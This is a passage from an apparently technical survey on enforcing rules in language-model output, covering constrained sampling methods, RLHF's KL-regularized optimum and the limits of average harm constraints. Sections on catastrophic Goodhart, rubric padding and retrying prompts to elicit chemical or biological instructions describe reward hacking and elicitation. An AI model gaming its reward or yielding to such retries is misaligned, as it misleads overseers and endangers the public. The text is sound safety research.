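| Acceptance rate, trained model | 0.416 | 0.306 |
| Overlap between texts, ideal | 0.032 | 0.337 |
| Overlap between texts, trained model | 0.040 | 0.344 |
| Overlap between texts, prompting alone | 0.156 | 0.554 |

The average number of draws fell from 435 to 2.4 for the required word and from 200 to 3.3 for the positive ending. Training for the required word used 800,000 samples. Counting samples alone, the reduction in draws offsets this after about 1,850 outputs.

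The overlap figures measure how often texts from the same method share runs of five words, so a higher figure means less variety. Prompting raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the texts were more alike and often generic. The prompted model tended to put "amazing" near the start, and its stories turned cheerful abruptly. In terms of the identity, prompting makes −ln a small and KL(q‖r) large. Prompting is still useful for collecting the first compliant samples, and the best results came from training that started with samples collected this way.

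A crude alternative to GUARD forced "amazing" as the last token if the word had not yet appeared. Its divergence from the ideal distribution was 6.06, compared with 0.63 for GUARD.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

GUARD checks a text only when it is complete, but many violations are visible earlier. Sequential Monte Carlo, which *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) proposed for controlling language models, uses these early signs. It develops several drafts, called particles, in parallel. In the version by Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, the software repeats four steps:

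1. Extend each draft by one token, with masking.
2. Multiply the draft's weight by the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens before masking.
3. Adjust the weight for any slower checks, such as running partly written code or asking another model to criticize it.
4. When the weights become too uneven, resample the drafts in proportion to weight, so that copies of heavy drafts replace light ones.

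Step 2 corrects the distortion from masking. With 100 drafts in the two-opening example, about 50 would start with each opening. When the banned word is about to appear, drafts with the first opening get a weight of 0.1 and drafts with the second get 0.9. Resampling leaves about 10 and 90, which are the right proportions.

The match is only approximate for a limited number of drafts. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the underlying estimate as consistent but biased, meaning it converges to the target as drafts are added but is systematically off before then. A single draft leaves nothing to resample, so the output is the same as with masking. Loula and colleagues' method needed 5 to 10 times fewer drafts than methods that apply the rule only at the end.

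Masking can be slow, because vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens and the software may have to check each one. Lipkin and colleagues instead draw a token from the model and check only that token. If it breaks the rule, they remove it and draw again. A second round of draws gives an unbiased estimate of the weight for step 2. The checker can be any program that can judge a partial text, and the method runs faster when the model already tends to follow the rule.

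Some uses of sequential Monte Carlo steer the output without guaranteeing that it follows the rule. Xefteri and colleagues guided the sampling with a tagger that predicts grammatical structure, to make sentences follow a given parse tree. Accuracy, measured as an F1 score out of 100, rose from 12 to about 93 for GPT-2 and from 35 to about 93 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Markov chain sampling

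A Markov chain sampler repeatedly revises one complete text. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a text generated with masking, cut it at a random point and generate a new ending, again with masking. They keep the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the base model and under masked generation. Every version follows the rule, and the distribution of the final text converges to q as the number of revisions grows.

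After ten revisions, the measured divergence was 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than with masking alone. Regenerating the whole text at each step gave the lowest divergence, below that of revising in small pieces.

Kim and colleagues tested a Markov chain that drew new texts from a trained model. It needed ten times the computation of GUARD's plain rejection to halve a simplified measure of divergence. A modified form of rejection, which sometimes discards compliant texts that π produces too often, halved it with only 1.36 times the computation. They chose a poor trained model for this test to make the differences visible.

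### Rejection that remembers

In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced the computation that exact rejection needs for some rules. After each draw, their software finds every token that would have broken the rule at each position in the text. It then excludes all continuations starting with those tokens from future draws, and accepted texts still follow q exactly. In a small example with sums such as "1+0+1", a failed draw of "0++" rules out nearly two thirds of the model's probability, while excluding only the failed text would rule out 9%.

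For one set of XML files, this method needed 440 draws to produce 100 valid files, and plain rejection did not get there in 2,000. They also compared several methods on turning 1,034 questions into database queries:

| Method | Correct answers | Samples per question |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 56.7% | 10.00 |
| Markov chain | 56.9% | 10.00 |
| Plain rejection | 57.6% | 2.06 |
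| Rejection with memory | 57.8% | 1.11 |

The last four accuracies are too close to rank, since results varied by more than a percentage point between runs. The clearer differences are in the computation required and in the lower accuracy of masking. The task suits rejection because about half of the unmodified model's queries already fitted the grammar.

The memory helps little when violations appear late and in many unrelated texts. If a rule requires a certain token at position 20, each failure rules out only one of a vast number of ways to reach that position. A ban on threats has the same problem if the scorer can judge only complete replies. Parys and colleagues suggest approximate methods for such cases.

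### Looking ahead with a hidden Markov model

Calculating the exact chance that a large language model will finish a text in a way that follows the rule takes too much computation, but a hidden Markov model can estimate it. The designer samples many texts from the language model and trains the hidden Markov model to imitate them. The rule takes the form of a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads one token at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. For a rule that requires three words, the state records which of them have appeared.

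Because both parts have short-range structure, a method like the forward-backward algorithm can compute how likely the hidden Markov model is to produce a compliant ending. The software multiplies each next-token probability by this estimate. In the two-opening example, an accurate hidden Markov model would estimate the chances of compliance at 0.1 and 0.9, which would correct the probabilities of the openings at the start. If its estimates are poor, the proportions will be wrong, but the automaton still excludes every token from which no compliant ending is possible.

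Dang and colleagues measured the effects of the automaton and the hidden Markov model separately. The automaton alone, which blocks tokens that leave no time to finish properly, raised compliance with the JSON rule from 95% to 100%. Generation took 1.10 times as long as with no enforcement, compared with 1.08 for masking. Adding the hidden Markov model raised this to between 3.1 and 10.2 times, depending on the model's size, and training it took a few hours on a GPU. They used it inside sequential Monte Carlo, so the weights could correct its errors. With 16 drafts, 71.6% of function calls were correct, compared with 69.7% for masked drafts. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports a faster way to look ahead, which took 1.14 times as long as the base model.

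Some short rules need enormous automata. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, tested 500 such rules, for example that at least one of up to 20 keywords must appear exactly once. Their method uses a more compact automaton and estimates the chance of compliance by sampling. These are their results with Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model:

| Method | Rules satisfied | Average time | Text quality (1 to 4) |
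|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Masking | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Earlier hidden-Markov method | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| Sun and Meel's method | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

The earlier method failed mostly because it ran out of time or memory. The quality scores cover only compliant outputs, so the earlier method's score comes from a different and probably easier set of rules. One masked output repeated "end" 46 times before it satisfied the rule near the length limit. Prompting a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, satisfied 61.2% of the rules. Sun and Meel prove a bound on their sampling error, but it doesn't cover the difference between the hidden Markov model and the language model it imitates.

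Automata are too simple to express many rules, including the full grammar of most programming languages, as *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that style and safety have no simple logical definition, and adapts the hidden Markov model to estimate such qualities instead, but this no longer guarantees that every output follows the rule. In *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations*, guidance of this kind reduced GPT-2's maximum toxicity score from 0.254 to 0.015.

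### Which method suits which rule

| Method | Rules it can handle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Grammars and other rules that software can check at each token | Distorts the output and may not finish |
| Rejection, including GUARD | Any rule that a scorer can check on a complete text | Slow if few texts comply |
| Rejection with memory | Rules with a quick check on partial texts | Slow if violations appear late |
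| Sequential Monte Carlo | Many kinds of rule, preferably with useful checks on partial texts | Approximate with few drafts |
| Markov chain | Mainly grammars | No clear sign of when to stop |
| Hidden-Markov guidance | Rules that a finite automaton can express | Needs a second model |

The most direct way to enforce a rule against threats is to use GUARD with a scorer that judges the whole text. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* explains that exact conditioning is intractable with such a scorer, and that sampling is ineffective when compliant texts are very rare. Threats are usually rare from a well-trained chatbot, though, so most of its replies pass the first time.

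### When no compliant output is found

GUARD assumes that at least one compliant text is possible. If none is, the loop never ends. A practical system therefore needs a limit on the number of draws and a fallback for when it reaches that limit.

If the acceptance rate is a, the chance that n draws all fail is (1 − a)ⁿ. At GUARD's rate of 0.416 for the required word, 26 draws reduce this chance to about one in a million. At the base model's rate of 0.0023, reaching the same chance would take about 6,000 draws. The rate can vary greatly between prompts, so a limit on the number of draws that works on average may fail often on hostile prompts.

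After the last failed draw, the system should return a fixed message the designer has already checked, or pass the request to a person. Releasing the least harmful of the rejected replies would break the rule. The fixed message changes the output distribution, because users will see it more often than q would produce it, but every output still follows the rule.

If 300 draws all fail, the acceptance rate is probably below 1%, but compliant text may still exist. The designer can then state the rule in the prompt, train the model further, or use more drafts in sequential Monte Carlo. If the rule is written as an automaton, software can check in advance whether any text within the length limit complies. If P differs from NP, no quick check works for every rule, because in the 3SAT example it would have to decide whether the formula has a solution.

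## How the method compares with RLHF's KL-regularized objective

RLHF and projection lead to distributions of the same form, in which the base model's probability for each reply is multiplied by an exponential of the reply's weighted score. In projection, the designer chooses the violation rate and computes the weight on the score needed to reach it, whereas in RLHF the designer sets the weight directly and the violation rate follows from it.

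### The objective and its optimum

In RLHF, a reward model gives each reply y a score r(y), and the developer trains π to maximize

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖p₀)

The weight β is the amount of reward the objective subtracts for each nat of KL divergence from p₀. Developers usually use a model that already follows instructions as the reference, so p₀ stands for that model here.

The optimum follows from the same argument as the projection. Define

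π_β(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking the logarithm of π(y)/π_β(y) and averaging over replies from π gives

KL(π‖π_β) = KL(π‖p₀) − E_π[r]/β + log Z

and multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β)

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π_β and lowers J otherwise, so π_β maximizes J. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* and noted that an early paper on RLHF had stated the formula without deriving it.

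If the reward is −1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, then r = −φ, and π_β is the projection with λ = 1/β. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) derives both the projection and RLHF's optimum from one equation and the fact that KL divergence is never negative. He also traces the formula through statistical physics, control theory and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

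The last equation also shows that an imperfectly trained model's J falls short of the maximum by exactly β times the model's KL divergence from the optimum, π_β. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to treat reaching a given value of J and approximating π_β to a given accuracy as a single problem.

### Choosing β or choosing the rate

With this reward, β = 0.417 reproduces the 1% limit of the four-reply example, because 1/0.417 is 2.40. But the match depends on the base model being harmful 10% of the time. What β really fixes is the factor by which the odds of harm fall, here exp(1/0.417) = 11. RLHF normally uses one β for all prompts, so the resulting rate varies with the prompt:

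| Base model's harmful share | Harmful share with β = 0.417 | λ needed for a 1% limit | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05% | 0 | none needed |
| 2% | 0.19% | 0.70 | 1.42 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 2.40 | 0.417 |
| 50% | 8.3% | 4.60 | 0.218 |
| 90% | 45% | 6.79 | 0.147 |

The prompts that most need the rule get the least protection from a fixed β.

For a yes/no rule and a single prompt, the conversion is short. If the base model breaks the rule at rate h and the limit b is lower, then

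1/β = λ = ln( h(1 − b) / (b(1 − h)) )

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) develops formulas of this kind and argues that a target rate is easier to interpret than β. However, the designer has to estimate h from samples, which is as hard as estimating λ when violations are rare.

β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the reward. If a retrained reward model gives harmful replies −0.5 where the old one gave −1, the same β of 0.417 leaves 3.2% harm in the four-reply example instead of 1%. Nothing in J would alert the developer to this.

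*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. At a fixed divergence, the violation rate still varies between prompts. A divergence of 0.071 nats lowers the rate to 1% in the four-reply example, but only to 31% on the prompt that draws a harmful reply half the time.

Real rewards also measure much more than harm. Suppose the reward is a reply's helpfulness, minus 1 if the reply is harmful. A harmful reply that is one point more helpful than a refusal gets the same reward as the refusal, so training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. In projection, φ measures only the violation, so extra helpfulness can't offset it. Safe RLHF, a variant with a separate cost score, reintroduces a limit on the average cost.

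All of these rates describe the optimum, which real training may not reach. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that some common ways of coding the KL term don't produce the intended gradient. A developer who wants to know the violation rate therefore has to measure it.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the optimum is best understood as an application of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior probability in light of evidence. The prior is the base model. The evidence is an imagined observation that the reply is acceptable, and reply y has probability exp(r(y)/β) of being acceptable. Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability. The updated distribution, called the posterior, is then

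p(y | acceptable) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

which is π_β. In the four-reply example with β = 0.417, a harmless reply is certainly acceptable and a harmful one is acceptable with probability 1/11.

A neural network can't usually represent the posterior exactly, so training has to approximate it. Variational inference, a standard technique for this, maximizes a lower bound on log Z:

log Z ≥ E_π[r]/β − KL(π‖p₀)

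The right side is RLHF's objective divided by β, and the gap between the two sides is KL(π‖π_β). In the example, the upper bound, log Z, is −0.095. The unmodified base model scores −0.240, a model that never does harm scores −0.105, and the model with exactly 1% harm reaches the bound.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley use this to explain why RLHF needs the KL term. Without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward, which may be a single text. This would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly and training explored every text. They add that methods such as the one by Khalifa and colleagues minimize a divergence without maximizing a reward, and work well. They conclude that divergence minimization explains RLHF's success, and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning language models.

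Later practice has weakened this argument. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), several large training runs for reasoning have succeeded with no KL penalty. In Kruszewski and colleagues' proof-writing experiment, training without the penalty also improved the model's first attempts, though it reduced variety. So reward maximization alone doesn't have to produce gibberish, at least when a program checks the answers and training stops well before the optimum.

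The more durable part of the argument is that the designer first defines the target distribution and then chooses a way to approximate it. Either step can go wrong without the other. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation to target the optimum of RLHF's objective for agents whose parameters are inaccessible. It leaves the model unchanged and samples from the posterior by sequential Monte Carlo. A small trained model predicts future reward, and its predictions determine which partial runs to copy or drop. On three sets of agent tasks, this method did better than prompting, and with enough computation it beat agents trained with GRPO.

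The Bayesian interpretation is less helpful for choosing β. If r is the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a reply is acceptable, β = 1 has a clear meaning, and halving β squares every likelihood, as though the designer had made the same observation twice. For most reward models, r isn't the logarithm of any known probability, so the reward counts as evidence only by analogy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on such settings.

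They also list a regularity that their view doesn't explain. When Bai and colleagues trained a model, its average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for the optimum gives this relation in the simple case where rewards under the base model follow a bell curve. If the curve's standard deviation is s, the optimum's average reward exceeds the base model's by s√(2·KL) at every β. But this compares optimal models at different values of β, not one model at different points in training.

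In 2026, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) extended the reading to rewards that are themselves uncertain. The uncertain reward can be replaced by a single effective reward,

±β log E[exp(±r/β)]

where the average is over the possible values of r. The plus sign comes from Bayesian averaging and the minus sign from guarding against the worst plausible case. Suppose a scorer thinks a reply is equally likely to be harmful (−1) or harmless (0), and β is 0.417. The effective reward is −0.25 with the plus sign and −0.75 with the minus sign. Bayesian averaging thus keeps 55% of the reply's weight, and the cautious version keeps 17%. For a safety rule, the cautious version seems the better choice, even though it gives up the Bayesian interpretation.

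### What each direction of KL tends to lose

RLHF minimizes KL(π‖π_β), while the distributional policy gradient minimizes KL(q‖π). When the network can't represent the target exactly, they accept different errors. The target in this table has two equally common kinds of good answer and 0.1% harm, and neither of the two available models matches it:

| | Target q | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|---|
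| First kind of answer | 49.95% | 98.9% | 40% |
| Second kind of answer | 49.95% | 1% | 40% |
| Harmful reply | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% |
| KL(q‖π) | 0 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| KL(π‖q) | 0 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

KL(q‖π) averages over texts from the target, so it heavily penalizes a model that has nearly dropped something the target often produces. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that this divergence goes to infinity as the model's probability for any such group of texts goes to zero. KL(q‖π) penalizes a model far less for producing texts that the target rarely produces, and by this measure the model with 20% harm is better. KL(π‖q) averages over the model's own texts, so it penalizes the harm more heavily than the loss of nearly half of the good answers.

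For a safety rule, minimizing KL(q‖π) tends to make the model follow the rule less reliably, while minimizing KL(π‖q) tends to make its answers less varied. Go and colleagues' measurements agree with this. A filter can remove violations afterwards, but it can't restore answers that the model no longer gives.

Minimizing KL(q‖π) also requires weighted samples in place of samples from the target. The simplest version, reward-weighted fine-tuning, weights replies from the base model by exp(r/β) and trains on them as ordinary examples. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that this minimizes KL(π_β‖π). In Fan's experiments with Qwen3 models, reward-weighted fine-tuning did about as well as standard methods. Different methods gave nearly identical updates when the samples covered the target well, but not when coverage was poor. *Beyond Mode Collapse*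 (2026) approximates the same divergence within each group of sampled answers.

Replacing RLHF's usual KL(π‖p₀) penalty with KL(p₀‖π) is a different change and doesn't bring the same benefit. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that it leads to a different target distribution, which may also be concentrated on a few answers.

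### Lowering β towards a ban

Like a finite λ, a finite reward never removes an output. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, then Z is at most 1 and

π_β(y) ≥ p₀(y) exp(−1/β)

With β = 0.417, no reply falls below 1/11 of its original probability, and with β = 0.1, none falls below about 1/22,000. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum keeps every output the reference model can produce, and presents this as protection against collapse onto a few outputs. The protection is weak, since with β = 0.01 the lower limit is about 10⁻⁴³ of the original probability. The same property is a defect when the goal is to ban an output, because any output the reference model can produce keeps some probability.

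With a yes/no reward, a smaller β brings the optimum, π_β, closer to the base model conditioned on compliance. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman proves that the KL divergence from this limit to π_β shrinks to zero, while the divergence from π_β to the limit is infinite at every β. RLHF's kind of training therefore cannot use the limit as its target, since every standard model gives violations some probability.

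A very small β causes a further problem when the network can't represent the target. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One model is valid 93% of the time and keeps the valid outputs in their original proportions. The other is valid 98% of the time but produces the same output 88% of the time. With these numbers, the second model's 0.05 advantage in reward outweighs its larger KL penalty whenever β is below about 0.064, giving it the higher J. Lowering β to enforce a rule more strictly can therefore make a varied model repetitive.

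GX-Chen and colleagues put the blame on the target. For any two outputs,

π_β(y₁)/π_β(y₂) = (p₀(y₁)/p₀(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

With β = 0.001, an example of weak regularization, a difference of 0.01 in reward between two outputs multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000. A perfectly trained model would then almost always give the same answer. If the rewards are equal, the ratio stays as it was in the base model, so no value of β makes a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one. The proposed remedy is to raise the reward of good outputs that the base model seldom produces, so that all good outputs become equally likely. This reportedly increases variety with no loss of quality.

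The two accounts cover different cases. The target is narrow when rewards are graded and β is small, but with a yes/no reward it is exactly as varied as the base model's compliant outputs, so any further narrowing comes from training. The remedy also departs from the principle of minimal change, since projection deliberately keeps the original proportions among compliant outputs. That departure is reasonable in a search for new molecules, one of the tests, but it's hard to see why a rule against threats should make unusual harmless replies as common as ordinary ones.

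### Can a reward express a proportion?

Reward maximization without a KL term cannot define distributional rules, such as a target of 50% biographies about women, because a reward is computed for one text at a time. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues state that this limit applies to rewards in general, but their own theorem shows why it does not hold when the objective includes a KL term.

Only 7.4% of GPT-2's biographies were about women, so reaching 50% means multiplying the odds by 12.5. If biographies of women get a reward of 1, all others get 0, and β is set to 1/ln 12.5, or 0.396, the optimum has exactly 50% women. Biographies of women still get the higher reward, but raising their share above 50% would increase the KL penalty by more than the expected reward.

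More generally, with the reward r(y) = −βλφ(y), RLHF's optimum is the projection. With several rules, the reward is a weighted sum with one λ for each rule. Conversely, every optimum of RLHF's objective is a projection, because it is the nearest distribution to the base model among those with the same average reward.

The reward can't supply λ. A designer who guessed β = 0.5 would get 37% women, and one who guessed 0.3 would get 69%. The right value depends on the base model, so a newer model that already wrote about women 15% of the time would reach 69% with the β that suited the old one. To find λ, the designer has to either solve the dual problem or train repeatedly and adjust. The reward loss of Smith and colleagues takes the first approach.

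Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, calls RLHF a special case of distribution matching, which is "strictly more general". As a method, distribution matching is more general because it allows other divergences and targets that give some outputs zero probability. But with the reward β log(q(y)/p₀(y)), any target q without zeros is the optimum of RLHF's objective, so the two approaches differ more in how the designer specifies the target than in which targets they can express.

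### When the reward is wrong

A reward model only approximates what people want, and the KL term is supposed to limit the damage from its errors. Whether it does depends on how extreme the errors can be. Kwa and colleagues study a reward that is the sum of true utility and an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, yet be no more useful than the base model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

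Suppose that under the base model the chance of an error above t is 1/t², and that a new model behaves the same way except that it produces errors above 10,000 once in a thousand replies. Those replies alone add at least 10 to the average reward, and the KL divergence is only 0.0105 nats. If the model instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 replies, the average reward rises by at least as much, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. The other replies are the same as before, so almost no user benefits.

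By contrast, Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then utility grows without bound as β falls. But they doubt that real errors are independent. They also stress that the catastrophic models are only some of the models with high scores, so training may not find them.

To see which case applies, they examined the scores that two open reward models gave to up to 30,000 texts. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated. Using the best one in 1% of replies would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by about 0.02, so the exploit wasn't worthwhile. The tests covered only one small and one medium reward model, and a much stronger search might find better exploits.

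In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to large increases in the probability of rare texts. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 4.6 nats in both cases, so the exploit no longer counts as a small change. They prove that limiting this divergence keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, it also kept the proxy reward closer to a better reward model's scores than KL did.

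A 0/1 harm score is bounded, which rules out the catastrophic case. Projection also lowers the probability of high-cost outputs, so its formula still works when the cost is unbounded. RLHF raises the probability of high-reward outputs, and if the reward is unbounded and heavy-tailed, the normalizing constant Z can be infinite, in which case no optimum exists.

Boundedness doesn't help with harm that the scorer misses. Suppose the scorer misses a fifth of the harmful replies in the four-reply example, so flagged harm makes up 8% of all replies and missed harm 2%. With β = 0.417, flagged harm drops to 0.8%, but missed harm rises slightly to 2.2% because unflagged replies gain probability. Lowering β further would not reduce missed harm. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes KL regularization as a last-resort hedge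 that limits how far a wrong reward can move the model but doesn't repair the reward.

### Written rules as rewards

Developers increasingly write their rules in plain language and have a model grade compliance. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging the reply to a given prompt, such as "cites a source" or "contains no threat". The rules often come from a longer public document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) puts rubrics, constitutions and principles in one Bayesian framework, and warns that ambiguous wording affects the training.

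*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses checklists as rewards in two ways. A judging model can mark each criterion separately, with software adding up the marks, or it can read the whole checklist and give one overall score. Training on checklists worked much better than training on a simple rating from the judge. *RUBAS* (2026) applies the idea to agent safety. A model reads the user's instruction, the risk category and the available tools, and writes a rubric that a program can apply, including text patterns that should appear only in unsafe responses. For harmless tasks, it usually turns off most of the safety criteria, so a miscategorized task would also get the wrong rule.

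In *SAVeR²* (2026), written scoring guidelines brought the grader's marks significantly closer to those of human annotators. The paper also combines several safety scores using hand-set weights, and training became unstable when one weight was four times the others.

A model can also learn to satisfy the checklist in ways that make its replies worse. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compares a reward for covering as many criteria as possible with one for content that is necessary and correct. Training on coverage produced replies that scored lower on all five measures of quality. The largest gap was 2.64 points on a seven-point scale, for conciseness, which suggests that the model had learned to pad its replies. Safety was 1.67 points lower, although neither reward was designed to teach it.

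Rubric rewards usually lack a bound b. The safety criterion is one term in a sum that other terms can outweigh. If a rubric has four criteria worth one point each, and one of them is "contains no threat", a threatening reply that meets the other three gets 3 points, while a refusal that meets only the safety criterion gets 1. With β = 0.417, the optimum multiplies the base model's ratio of the threatening reply's probability to the refusal's by 121. Increasing the weight on safety reduces this factor, but the developer still doesn't know the resulting rate of threats for any prompt, and every threat keeps a nonzero probability.

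A developer can keep the rubric for quality but remove the safety criterion from the summed score. The grader's output on that criterion becomes φ, the developer sets the limit b, and λ is estimated from samples of the model trained on the rest of the rubric. This restores an explicit limit on violations, but it holds only on average and only for violations the grader detects.

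## When a constraint on the average leaves individual harmful outputs

Even if a scorer makes no mistakes and a trained model meets its limit on average harm exactly, some users can still receive harmful replies. Users can retry, projection can cut mild and severe harm by the same factor, very safe replies can offset unsafe ones, and harm can concentrate in a few prompts. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

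### Many attempts at a small probability

Under a 1% limit on harmful replies, the risk is small for someone who asks one question, but a person who wants the harmful reply can send the same prompt again. If the model gives harmful replies at rate b, the probability of getting at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

With b = 0.01 and n = 100, this chance is 63%. It passes 50% at 69 attempts, which a short script can make in minutes. A stricter limit only makes the search longer. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 1%, and reaching 63% takes about 10,000 attempts.

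Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They studied prompts that ask for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Many had elicitation probabilities below 1% but above zero. Repeated sampling sometimes produced useful instructions even when a model usually refused the prompt.

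Small probabilities also add up when nobody retries. If 1,000 people each send one prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the chance that at least one gets the harmful reply is again 63%. How much this matters depends on the harm. The total damage from insults grows roughly with their number, so limiting the rate is reasonable. With a working recipe for a toxic gas, one success may be enough, because the recipient can keep the recipe and pass it on.

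### Mild and severe harm fall together

In the four-reply example, the 1% limit still leaves four mild cases for every severe one, because projection scales the probabilities of all replies with the same feature value by the same factor.

A graded score changes this ratio. Suppose φ is 1 for mild harm, 10 for severe harm and 0 otherwise. The base model's average is then 0.28. If the designer limits the average to 0.05, λ is 0.54 and the results are very different:

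| | Base model | Yes/no feature, at most 1% | Graded score, average at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild harm | 8% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Severe harm | 2% | 0.2% | 0.009% |
| Mild cases per severe case | 4 | 4 | about 530 |

The graded score nearly eliminates severe harm but leaves six times as much mild harm as the yes/no limit.

However, this improvement comes from the exponential formula, not from the limit on the average. A model with severe harm in 0.5% of its outputs and no mild harm also has an average score of 0.05, so it satisfies the same constraint with over 50 times as much severe harm as the projection. Training only approximates the projection, so a designer who measures only the average could not tell which of these models they had.

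### Very safe replies that offset unsafe ones

In the examples so far, a harmless reply scores 0. Some systems instead use a learned score that is positive for unsafe replies and negative for safe ones, and the safer a reply seems, the lower its score. A very safe reply can then offset an unsafe one in the average.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* with a model that answers two prompts, one with a cost of −10 and the other with a cost of +5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. They call this effect safety compensation.

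The four-reply example shows how much harm compensation can hide. Let the costs be −1 for a useful reply, −10 for a refusal, 5 for mild harm and 20 for severe harm. The base model's average cost is

0.70 × (−1) + 0.20 × (−10) + 0.08 × 5 + 0.02 × 20 = −1.9

The base model already satisfies a limit of zero on the average, so λ is 0 and the projection leaves the model unchanged, with one reply in ten still harmful. Refusals contribute −2.0 to the average and all other replies contribute +0.1, so the model would break the limit without the negative scores for refusals.

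A feature that scores harmful replies 1 and harmless replies 0 avoids this problem. Harmless replies still lower the average, but none can score below 0, so the share of harmful replies cannot exceed the bound.

### Harm concentrated in a few prompts

Suppose 1% of prompts draw harmful replies half the time and the other 99% never do. The average rate of harm is 0.5%. A 1% limit on that average changes nothing, because the model already complies. A second model with a 0.5% rate on every prompt has the same average, but it is much safer for anyone who sends the worst prompts:

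| | Harm spread evenly | Harm concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of harm | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Rate on the worst prompts | 0.5% | 50% |
| Chance of harm within five attempts at a worst prompt | 2.5% | 97% |

Concentration therefore also makes retrying far more effective. Jones and colleagues observe that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few prompts with the largest elicitation probabilities. They track the largest probability separately, as the "worst-query risk", because a low average can hide it.

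Tightening the overall limit reduces harmful replies to the bad prompts, but slowly. If the designer lowers the limit to 0.1% and uses one multiplier for all prompts, the model still gives harmful replies to the bad prompts 10% of the time. Reducing that rate to 1% requires an overall limit of 0.01%, and the designer would need to know how concentrated the harm is to choose that limit. Where practical, setting a separate limit for each prompt avoids this problem.

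### What an average does guarantee

A limit on the average does restrict individual outputs if the cost is never negative. Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, states that for any t > 0

P(φ ≥ t) ≤ E[φ] / t

The proof is that replies with φ ≥ t contribute at least t · P(φ ≥ t) to the average, and no other reply contributes a negative amount.

If a harm score runs from 0 to 10 and its average is at most 0.1, then at most 10% of replies can score 1 or more, at most 2% can score 5 or more, and at most 1% can score 10. Without further information, these limits can't be tightened. For example, a model that scores 10 in 1% of replies and 0 in the rest averages exactly 0.1.

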